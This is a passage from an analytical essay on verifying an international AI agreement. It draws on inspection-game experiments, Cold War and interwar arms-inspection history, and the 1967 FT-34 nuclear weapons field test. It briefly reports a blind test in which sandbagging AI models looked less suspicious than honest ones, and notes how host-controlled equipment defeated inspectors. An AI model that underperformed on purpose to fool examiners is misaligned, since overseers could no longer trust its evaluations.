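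Half of the sessions began with the light penalty and half with the heavy one. The ranges below come from Rauhut and Junker (2009), *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, and cover the middle half of the rounds in each condition.

| | Equilibrium | Sessions with the light penalty first | Sessions with the heavy penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, light penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
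| Theft, heavy penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, light penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, heavy penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

In Rauhut's regression, the heavier penalty reduced inspections by 15 percentage points, much less than the 63 the theory predicts. The estimated fall in theft was 21 points, though the theory predicts none.

The thieves were responding to the inspections they faced. Under the light penalty, an inspection rate of 52 percent made a theft worth about 1.9 points on average. Under the heavy penalty, a rate of 36 percent made it worth −4 points. A player who calculated perfectly would have stolen every time under the light penalty and never under the heavy one. Yet a third to a half of the players still stole under the heavy penalty, even though the chance of detection was well above the deterrence threshold.

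### Slow learning and noisy choice

Rauhut compared the results with a learning model called fictitious play, in which each player expects the other to choose each action as often as they have so far, and picks the best response to that. He concluded that people learn only slowly in inspection games. Inspectors used to a light penalty may keep inspecting often after a heavy one replaces it, which makes theft unprofitable until they inspect less often.

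Rauhut and Junker used simulated players to test another explanation, that people choose partly at random. The simulated players remembered exactly how often they had encountered an inspection or a theft, but knew nothing about the other side's payoffs. Without randomness, the players' average behaviour matched the equilibrium. Rauhut and Junker then added two kinds of randomness.

The first kind made players misjudge how often the other side acted. In the extreme case, a thief has no idea how likely an inspection is and guesses at random between 0 and 100 percent. The thief steals whenever the guess is below the threshold, which happens 83 percent of the time under the light penalty and 20 percent under the heavy one. Heavier penalties therefore deter a thief who ignores the inspector's reasoning.

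The second kind of noise affected the whole decision, as if players acted partly on a whim. It fitted the Leipzig results well when noise and calculation had roughly equal weight, while the first kind did not fit them well at any level.

A simplified version of the second model shows why noise makes penalties effective. In it, players scale payoffs so that the largest possible gain or loss counts as 1, then add random noise of up to 1 in either direction. If inspectors inspect with probability c, players steal with probability 1 − 0.6c under the light penalty and 0.625(1 − c) under the heavy one. Inspectors inspect as often as players steal, so both rates settle at about 62 percent under the light penalty and 38 percent under the heavy one, fairly close to the rates observed in Leipzig.

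The fit is suggestive, but Rauhut and Junker chose the amount of noise to match the same data, and they acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of noise. The design also makes randomness hard to measure, because the predicted theft rate of 50 percent is what people would produce by tossing coins.

If slow learning were the only cause, the deterrent effect of a heavier penalty would fade over a long treaty as inspectors learned to inspect less often, but it would last if people choose partly at random however much experience they have. Fifteen rounds under each penalty are too few to tell which explanation is right. In the sessions that began with the light penalty, theft was still rising by about 19 percentage points per 15 rounds, after allowing for the change of penalty, while in the other sessions it showed no trend.

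### What happens when inspections become cheaper

The classical model's second odd prediction is that the violation rate depends on what inspections cost the inspector. Dorris and Glimcher (2004), in *Activity in Posterior Parietal Cortex is Correlated with the Relative Subjective Desirability*, tested this while studying how the brain represents choices. In their game, an employee can work for a guaranteed reward or shirk. Shirking pays twice as much if the employer doesn't inspect and nothing if the employer does.

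The employer gets 2 if the employee works and nothing from undetected shirking. Catching a shirker is worth 1, and every inspection costs I, so inspecting breaks even when the employee shirks with probability I. That is the equilibrium shirking rate. In equilibrium, the employer inspects half the time, whatever the inspection cost.

Five people played as employees against another person, and eight played against a computer program that predicted their next choice from their past ones. After 50 practice trials, the experimenters ran five blocks of 150 trials, with I set at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in random order. Players had to work out the payoffs by trial and error, and typically earned about $35. Two monkeys played the same game for water, choosing with eye movements.

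Employees shirked more when inspections cost the employer more. Nobody had told them the cost, but they learned it from how often shirking went unpunished. This supports the view that cheaper inspections reduce cheating. But at the lowest costs, 0.1 and 0.3, both people and monkeys shirked more than the equilibrium predicts. At 0.7 and 0.9, the monkeys shirked less than predicted.

Dorris and Glimcher attribute the extra shirking at low costs mainly to a lack of information. An employee who works gets the same reward whether or not the employer inspects, so the employee has to shirk occasionally to learn the risk of being caught. A state that always complied with an AI treaty would likewise never learn how good its rival's examiners were, and might be tempted to test them with a small violation. Noisy choice could also explain the pattern, since it pushes low rates up and high rates down.

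Some players were also somewhat predictable. Three of the eight who played the computer made choices that depended on their previous choice more than chance would explain. They were playing the role of employee, but an inspecting state that chose its inspection dates by judgement might fall into similar habits, and its rival would have good reason to look for them. A randomising device such as von Stengel's roulette wheel would avoid this.

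### When the inspector collects the fine

In Leipzig, inspectors received the same reward for catching a thief whether the penalty was 6 or 25. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, studied a game in which standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations and bonuses for compliance increase them. Both predictions hold if the inspector collects the fine and pays the bonus. Fines then work as they do in Avenhaus's model of Munich ticket checks, while bonuses make inspections more expensive and so raise the violation rate at which inspections break even. In the experiment, fines deterred violations, as predicted.

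The prediction about bonuses matters for proposals to pay a state for complying. In the one-period example from the classical models, the equilibrium violation rate was 0.10. If the inspecting state had to pay its rival 1 after every inspection that found nothing, the rate would rise to 0.28, because the inspecting state would save money by not inspecting. A payment that doesn't depend on whether an inspection takes place avoids this. The deposit held by a neutral country would work even better if the inspecting state got it back after proving a violation, although this would also give the inspecting state a reason to make false accusations.

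### Whether penalties can replace deeper access

Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, describe a game in which a heavier penalty can fully make up for a lower chance of detection. An inspector who looks catches a violation with probability λ and collects a fine f, and an undetected violation gains the violator l. If an inspection costs c, the equilibrium rates are:

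- violation rate = c / [λ(l + f)]
- inspection rate = l / [λ(l + f)]

Both rates depend on λ and l + f only through their product, λ(l + f). With l = 4, cutting λ from 0.6 to 0.4 changes neither rate if the fine f rises from 6 to 11, because the product stays at 6.

This substitution works because the inspector receives the fine, but rival states rarely collect fines from each other. The Leipzig game is closer to their situation in this respect, because a heavier penalty did not benefit the inspectors.

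Suppose that the Leipzig inspectors had found only 70 percent of the thefts they looked for. In equilibrium, the theft rate would then be 71 percent for any penalty above about 7, so raising the penalty further would not reduce theft. In the simplified model, where players choose partly at random, theft would fall from 77 percent under the light penalty to 48 percent under the heavy one. A penalty of about 11 in that model would bring theft back to 62 percent, the same rate as with perfect inspections and a penalty of 6. No one has tested this, because inspections never missed a violation in either the Leipzig or the work-or-shirk game.

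Heavier penalties worked in Leipzig partly because inspectors didn't cut back as much as the theory predicts. In theory, penalties also deter if a treaty fixes the frequency of inspections, so two states needn't rely on their inspectors being slow to adjust. In the base case of a leading and a trailing state, grey-box access to the trailing state's models would be enough if that state's loss from being caught were about 2.7 times as large. Black-box access would be enough only if the loss were more than nine times as large, and it is hard to see what sanction could impose such a loss on a great power.

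The Leipzig results also suggest leaving a margin above the threshold, since so many people stole when theft clearly didn't pay. A state also shouldn't expect heavier penalties to reduce inspections much if the inspectors decide how often to inspect. In theory, the heavy penalty would have cut inspections by about three-quarters, which would be valuable to a state worried about its secrets. In the experiment, inspections fell by 15 percentage points, far less than predicted.

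### From students to governments

Governments might make fewer random choices than students playing for 50 cents, because they have analysts and their officials check one another's reasoning before anyone acts. If so, they would play closer to the equilibrium, and heavier penalties would deter less unless the treaty fixed the inspection schedule. But governments would have far less chance to learn by experience, since the 30 rounds that the students played in one session would take 30 years at one inspection a year.

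The Leipzig players were also anonymous and met new partners at random in every round, so they couldn't build a reputation or retaliate later. Two rival states would face each other every time. Inspectors in the experiment lost nothing from a theft and earned a reward for catching one, so they did best when theft was common, whereas a state that feared its rival's secret AI program would much rather find that there was none.

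States might eventually leave some inspection decisions to AI systems, whose errors may differ from people's. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to solve programming problems and another to check its work. They describe a similar difficulty, in which stronger penalties discourage bad answers but also weaken the incentive to check.

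None of the three experiments reduces the inspected player's payoff for secrets lost during an inspection. In Leipzig, a player who didn't steal lost nothing when inspected, and in the work-or-shirk game an employee who worked earned the same whether or not they were inspected. Nosenzo and colleagues even considered bonuses for people who complied. The players also couldn't refuse an inspection or choose how deep it went, so we can learn little from the results about how much access people would concede.

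An experiment could add these features fairly easily. The inspected player could choose between a shallow inspection that finds 60 percent of violations and a deep one that finds 90 percent but costs that player three times as much, or could refuse both and end the agreement. In theory, charging the same amount whether or not the player had cheated should not affect the decision to cheat, but real players might resent being charged when they had not cheated, and so cheat more. A second version could give the inspector part of what the inspected player lost, to test whether people refuse deep inspections more often when their rival profits from them.

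## The historical record: inspections that were refused and inspections that were accepted

The players in the laboratory experiments could not refuse an inspection, but governments can and often have. Coe and Vaynman tested their bargaining model on the dispute over Iraq's weapons, the disarmament talks between the world wars, and the Cold War. In that model, states can agree without inspections if they can see enough from outside. If they can't, they can agree only if inspections would reveal little else of military value.

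### Iraq, 1991–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon before the war and still had the scientists to try again. Foreign intelligence services had monitored Iraq poorly from outside. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

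Inspectors therefore had to be able to go almost anywhere. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him from assassination. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

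The model predicts no agreement in these circumstances, and there was none. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved sites connected with Saddam's security. In captured recordings, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but high-level American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons. When US intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that the programmes continued, they relied almost entirely on presumption, and the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them because Iraq was so good at concealment.

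Coe and Vaynman argue that without the danger to the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings and the pattern of obstruction are good evidence for the first claim, although Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so inspectors would have had to stay permanently. The second claim is less certain because Washington was already trying to remove Saddam and might not have left him in power even if it had been satisfied about his weapons.

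### Warships, armies and aircraft between the world wars

The great powers discussed limits on ships, armies and aircraft after the First World War but agreed only on ships. The Washington and London naval treaties limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships but, as the model predicts, included no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one soon. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but governments thought this hardly mattered.

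Limits on armies and air forces required knowing how fast a country could expand them. That depended on its trained reserves, its stocks of material and its aircraft factories, which could switch from airliners to bombers. Only inspectors could see enough of this. Allied supervisors had checked German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and Britain and France believed the supervision had worked.

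Britain refused similar inspections at home because some of its military stocks had fallen dangerously low. In the Treaty of Locarno it had guaranteed France's security against a German attack, and ministers feared that France would stop relying on the guarantee if it saw what one of them called the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. The powers reached no agreement on land or air forces.

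Britain was hiding a weakness and worried about what a friendly country would conclude from it. Similarly, a state whose AI models were worse than other governments believed could lose influence over allies as well as rivals if it allowed even a black-box test.

A rival explanation is that governments were trying to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman found little support for this in conference transcripts or internal British and American papers. States could not agree on which weapons were offensive, and each tended to describe the ones it relied on most as defensive. A weapon's visibility to outsiders explains the pattern better. Visibility doesn't explain why the naval limits lasted only until the mid-1930s, though, since battleships were no easier to hide by then.

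### The Freeze and SALT I

In 1951 the CIA already recognised the trade-off between transparency and security and compared what each side would learn from inspections. It expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspections of atomic research. It expected the United States to learn more about general matters, such as the economy and military training, because Soviet society was more closed.

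In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with each side allowing extensive inspections on its territory. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials also had doubts, because checking a ban on new re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, could reveal details of US warheads. They eventually decided that inspecting the sites that made these vehicles was not in the American interest, but they also concluded that they could not verify Soviet compliance without more observation.

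The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) addressed similar issues and produced agreements in 1972 without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites, which by then let each side watch the other's missiles from above. Neither side needed to visit the other's production sites, which still held secrets.

The comparison is useful because the two proposals were so alike, but more than satellites had changed between them. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which was another reason it objected. By 1972 it had largely caught up, which made a limit on numbers easier to accept.

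### Two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles

Satellites could watch missiles in fixed silos, but intermediate-range missiles were smaller and travelled on launchers that could move at night. In the talks of 1980–83, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at missile-related facilities. The Soviet Union, whose factories also held secrets about missiles that the treaty would not ban, refused. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. They concluded that the United States could not accept its own proposal, and the CIA recommended no inspections at all.

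When talks resumed in 1985, American negotiators looked for a narrower form of inspection. They proposed access to only one production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987 and eliminated all their land-based missiles of this class.

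This fits the model's prediction. The INF case is also the closest to a sealed test of an AI model, because inspectors used the sensor to answer one agreed question. Neither side got the near-certain detection that the original American proposal was meant to provide.

However, part of the change was in Soviet judgement. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and the new leadership decided that the military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections might embarrass the generals but would have little effect on the balance of power. A leader who wanted a treaty for other reasons, such as saving money, would have been inclined to reach that conclusion anyway. It is therefore hard to tell how far the lower estimate of the danger was a cause of the agreement rather than a result of wanting one.

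### How much the cases prove

Coe and Vaynman chose the cases because they differ in period, weapons and the kinds of states involved. They say these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This makes the cases important, but a few very expensive rivalries may not be typical of arms control negotiations. Coe and Vaynman also had to rely on what officials said and wrote to judge how severe the trade-off was, and they had far fewer internal documents from the Soviet side than from the American and British sides.

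Several shorter examples from the Cold War and after strengthen the argument. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the Soviet Union accepted inspections on a continent where it had few military secrets to protect, so it was not opposed to inspections on principle. But it described compulsory inspections under a nuclear test ban as espionage. In 1963 the two sides settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and left out underground tests because they could not agree on verification. In the 1990s the United States opposed routine inspections of biological facilities, primarily to protect its biodefence programme, even though it had discovered an enormous Soviet biological weapons programme.

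Public proposals are weaker evidence. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it was confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and look worse for doing so. A government that publicly offered to open its AI models to a rival might likewise do so only because it expected the rival to refuse.

Earlier researchers mostly blamed domestic politics for the failure of arms control. American hawks demanded more inspections than the Soviet Union would allow, while doves would accept fewer. Coe and Vaynman see this as a disagreement about how likely the Soviet Union was to cheat and how much cheating would matter. If inspections had revealed only whether a state was cheating, they argue, the two states could have agreed to enough inspections to satisfy the most sceptical group.

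That is a good reply to people who oppose a treaty because they doubt its verification, but not to people who would oppose it anyway and use verification as an excuse. A company or an army that benefits from an arms race may keep asking for deeper inspections because it knows the rival will refuse. The historical cases show that fear of exposure often blocked agreements, but not how many of those agreements would have succeeded without it.

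### The field test of 1967

In 1967 the United States had inspectors examine real nuclear weapons to measure what they could find and what they would learn. American diplomats had offered to destroy weapons and transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union transferred 40,000. Officials wanted to know whether they could let Soviet inspectors watch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP* describes the experiment, Field Test 34 (FT-34), as the culmination of a joint programme of the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to study whether arms control measures were feasible.

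The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), since declassified, describes the test in detail. Over four months, 26 inspectors worked at four weapons plants. Nearly all the inspectors were serving military officers with some experience of nuclear weapons or chemistry. The organisers mixed 40 real weapons with 32 fakes, and teams of two or four inspectors had to tell them apart. Classification specialists followed the inspectors and recorded every secret the plants exposed to them.

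The teams had four levels of access to the weapons, each including everything in the one before. Afterwards, specialists from weapons laboratories considered on paper what inspectors could have done with a fifth level, a full view of the weapons being taken apart. A separate group of experts rated how valuable the information from each level would be to a foreign country.

| Access to the weapons | Fakes identified | Real weapons called fake | Classified items exposed in the whole operation | Rated value of the information |
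|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside only: size, weight, visible features | 3% | 15% | 34 | 9 |
| 2. Also open access doors and Geiger counters | 40% | 10% | 41 | 18 |
| 3. Also photographs and instruments that identify radioactive materials | 53% | 8% | 60 | 27 |
| 4. Also X-ray images | 62% | 5% | 112 | 97 |
| 5. Full view of disassembly (on paper only) | 100% | 0% | not counted | 445 |

At the lowest level of access, inspectors were more likely to reject a real weapon than a fake one. Similarly, in the blind test of sandbagging AI models, honest models looked more suspicious than dishonest ones. Deeper access to the weapons raised detection and reduced false alarms. Even so, if the errors were independent, a state that honestly presented 18 real weapons for inspection at level 4 would have about a 60 percent chance of at least one false accusation.

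Detection improved mainly at the lower levels, while leakage grew mainly at the higher ones. Moving from level 1 to level 2 caught another 37 percent of the fakes and added about 9 to the value of what inspectors learned. Moving from level 3 to level 4 caught only another 9 percent and added 70. The count of classified items is a rougher measure of leakage, because plants sometimes revealed the same secret in several ways. If each secret is counted once, inspectors saw 33 at the lowest level and 60 at the highest.

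These results resemble the invented numbers in the small model of a leading and a trailing state. Level 2 would barely deter a state with a deterrence threshold of 0.4. Deterring a state with a threshold of 0.8 would require giving inspectors a full view of disassembly, which would give away several times as much as the X-rays. The experts' average for that level is uncertain, though, because a few rated complete design information extremely high.

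The detection figures also depend on how the fakes were designed. The organisers built four kinds and designed three of them to be detectable at level 2, 3 or 4. They expected the fourth, a modified warhead from an anti-aircraft missile, to pass inspection at every level tested in the field. A state that wanted to cheat would build only the fourth kind, and inspectors with access up to level 4 might then catch very little. FT-34 is therefore better evidence of what inspections reveal than of how well they deter a determined cheat.

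### Secrets in the surroundings

Many of the exposed secrets came from the plants rather than the weapons. Empty shipping containers revealed the dimensions of the components that fitted into them. One team picked up a tiny sample of radioactive material in an area that staff had already cleaned, and analysis of the sample revealed classified information. According to a staff memo of the Atomic Energy Commission (1967), which owned the plants, even fairly modest access had exposed sensitive design information through tools, fixtures and handling equipment.

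The commission's staff thought that a single facility used only for destroying weapons could avoid this. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that, with masked weapons and universal tools, such a facility would reduce the number of exposed items from 34 to 1 at the lowest level and from 60 to 5 at level 3. With X-rays, the number would fall only from 112 to 59, because most of the remaining secrets were inside the weapons.

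Examiners of AI models would face a similar difference. Before an examination, a developer can move a model to separate computers, away from the developer's research records, internal tools and staff. That would hide much of what shallow access might otherwise reveal by accident, but it would do little to protect what an examiner learns by studying the model's internals. To protect that, the states would need something closer to a sealed environment.

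FT-34 also showed that inspectors who relied on the host's test equipment rarely detected deception. They checked samples of uranium and plutonium in the plants' own laboratories, where technicians secretly substituted materials and altered instruments. The inspectors detected 7 of 187 deceptions, most of them because equipment failed or a staff member made a mistake. A team of three professional scientists from the uranium plant's operator detected none of the 12 used against them.

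At that rate of about 4 percent, a cheating state would have an even chance of being caught after about 18 deceptions, if each carried the same independent risk. But the deceptions improved during the test, and the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that inspectors needed complete control of the laboratory. A state that examined a rival's AI model through an interface run by the rival would be in much the same position as the FT-34 inspectors.

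### How much inspectors actually take away

A state deciding whether to admit inspectors tends to count everything they might see. In FT-34, the inspectors recorded on average only 56 percent of the classified items exposed to them, including items they captured in sketches and photographs without noticing. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency attributed the shortfall to the inspectors' limited skill, since specialists watching the same operations had identified every item. The inspectors had received only ten days of training, and a rival would presumably send better people.

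The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected sensitive sites for much longer. Baker lists protecting state and commercial secrets among the pressures on the negotiators who designed such inspections. Nearly all states still agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are and to let inspectors take measurements, check building layouts and keep equipment under surveillance. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

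This is useful evidence against the view that governments will never accept the risk of leaks, since they often have. It is weaker evidence of how much has leaked, because a state that never discovered a leak would not have complained about it. The inspections in Iraq are a reason for caution, because a rival used the inspectors for spying, as Iraq had feared.

Baker's review also finds that the strongest verification systems for nuclear non-proliferation, arms limits and test bans have had no known major failures, and that they caught the few serious violations states are known to have attempted. But an earlier non-proliferation system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite those inspections, so governments strengthened the system. An AI agreement that examined only declared models would have the same weakness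 as the earlier system.

### Where AI models differ from weapons

AI inspections most resemble nuclear weapons inspections in their circumstances. In both cases the inspected state may control the equipment, the surroundings may reveal more than the object, and the most serious violation may be at an undeclared site. Baker also points out that both kinds of agreement must cover companies as well as governments and protect secrets from well-resourced opponents.

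The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker for accounting. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material and check that what leaves one place arrives at another. FT-34 showed that this is difficult in practice, since one team's records for a batch of weapons were off by 800 pounds. That was only about 3 percent of the batch's weight, but it equaled 93 percent of the weight of the uranium and plutonium recovered from it. Inspectors can't weigh an AI model, and a state could delete a forbidden model in front of them while keeping a copy on a drive in another building.

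Inspections of weapons and of AI models differ most in what an inspector can take away. Someone who watches a warhead being taken apart may learn how to build a better one, but still needs uranium or plutonium, factories and years of work, while someone who copies an AI model's weights needs only the computers to run it. None of the inspections in these cases could have given the inspecting state a working weapon. The historical record is therefore a better guide to how states might treat queries and supervised tests than to whether they would hand over full weights.

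Copying also removes the protection that visitors' lack of skill gave the FT-34 plants, because an examiner who keeps the weights can later find whatever the first search missed.
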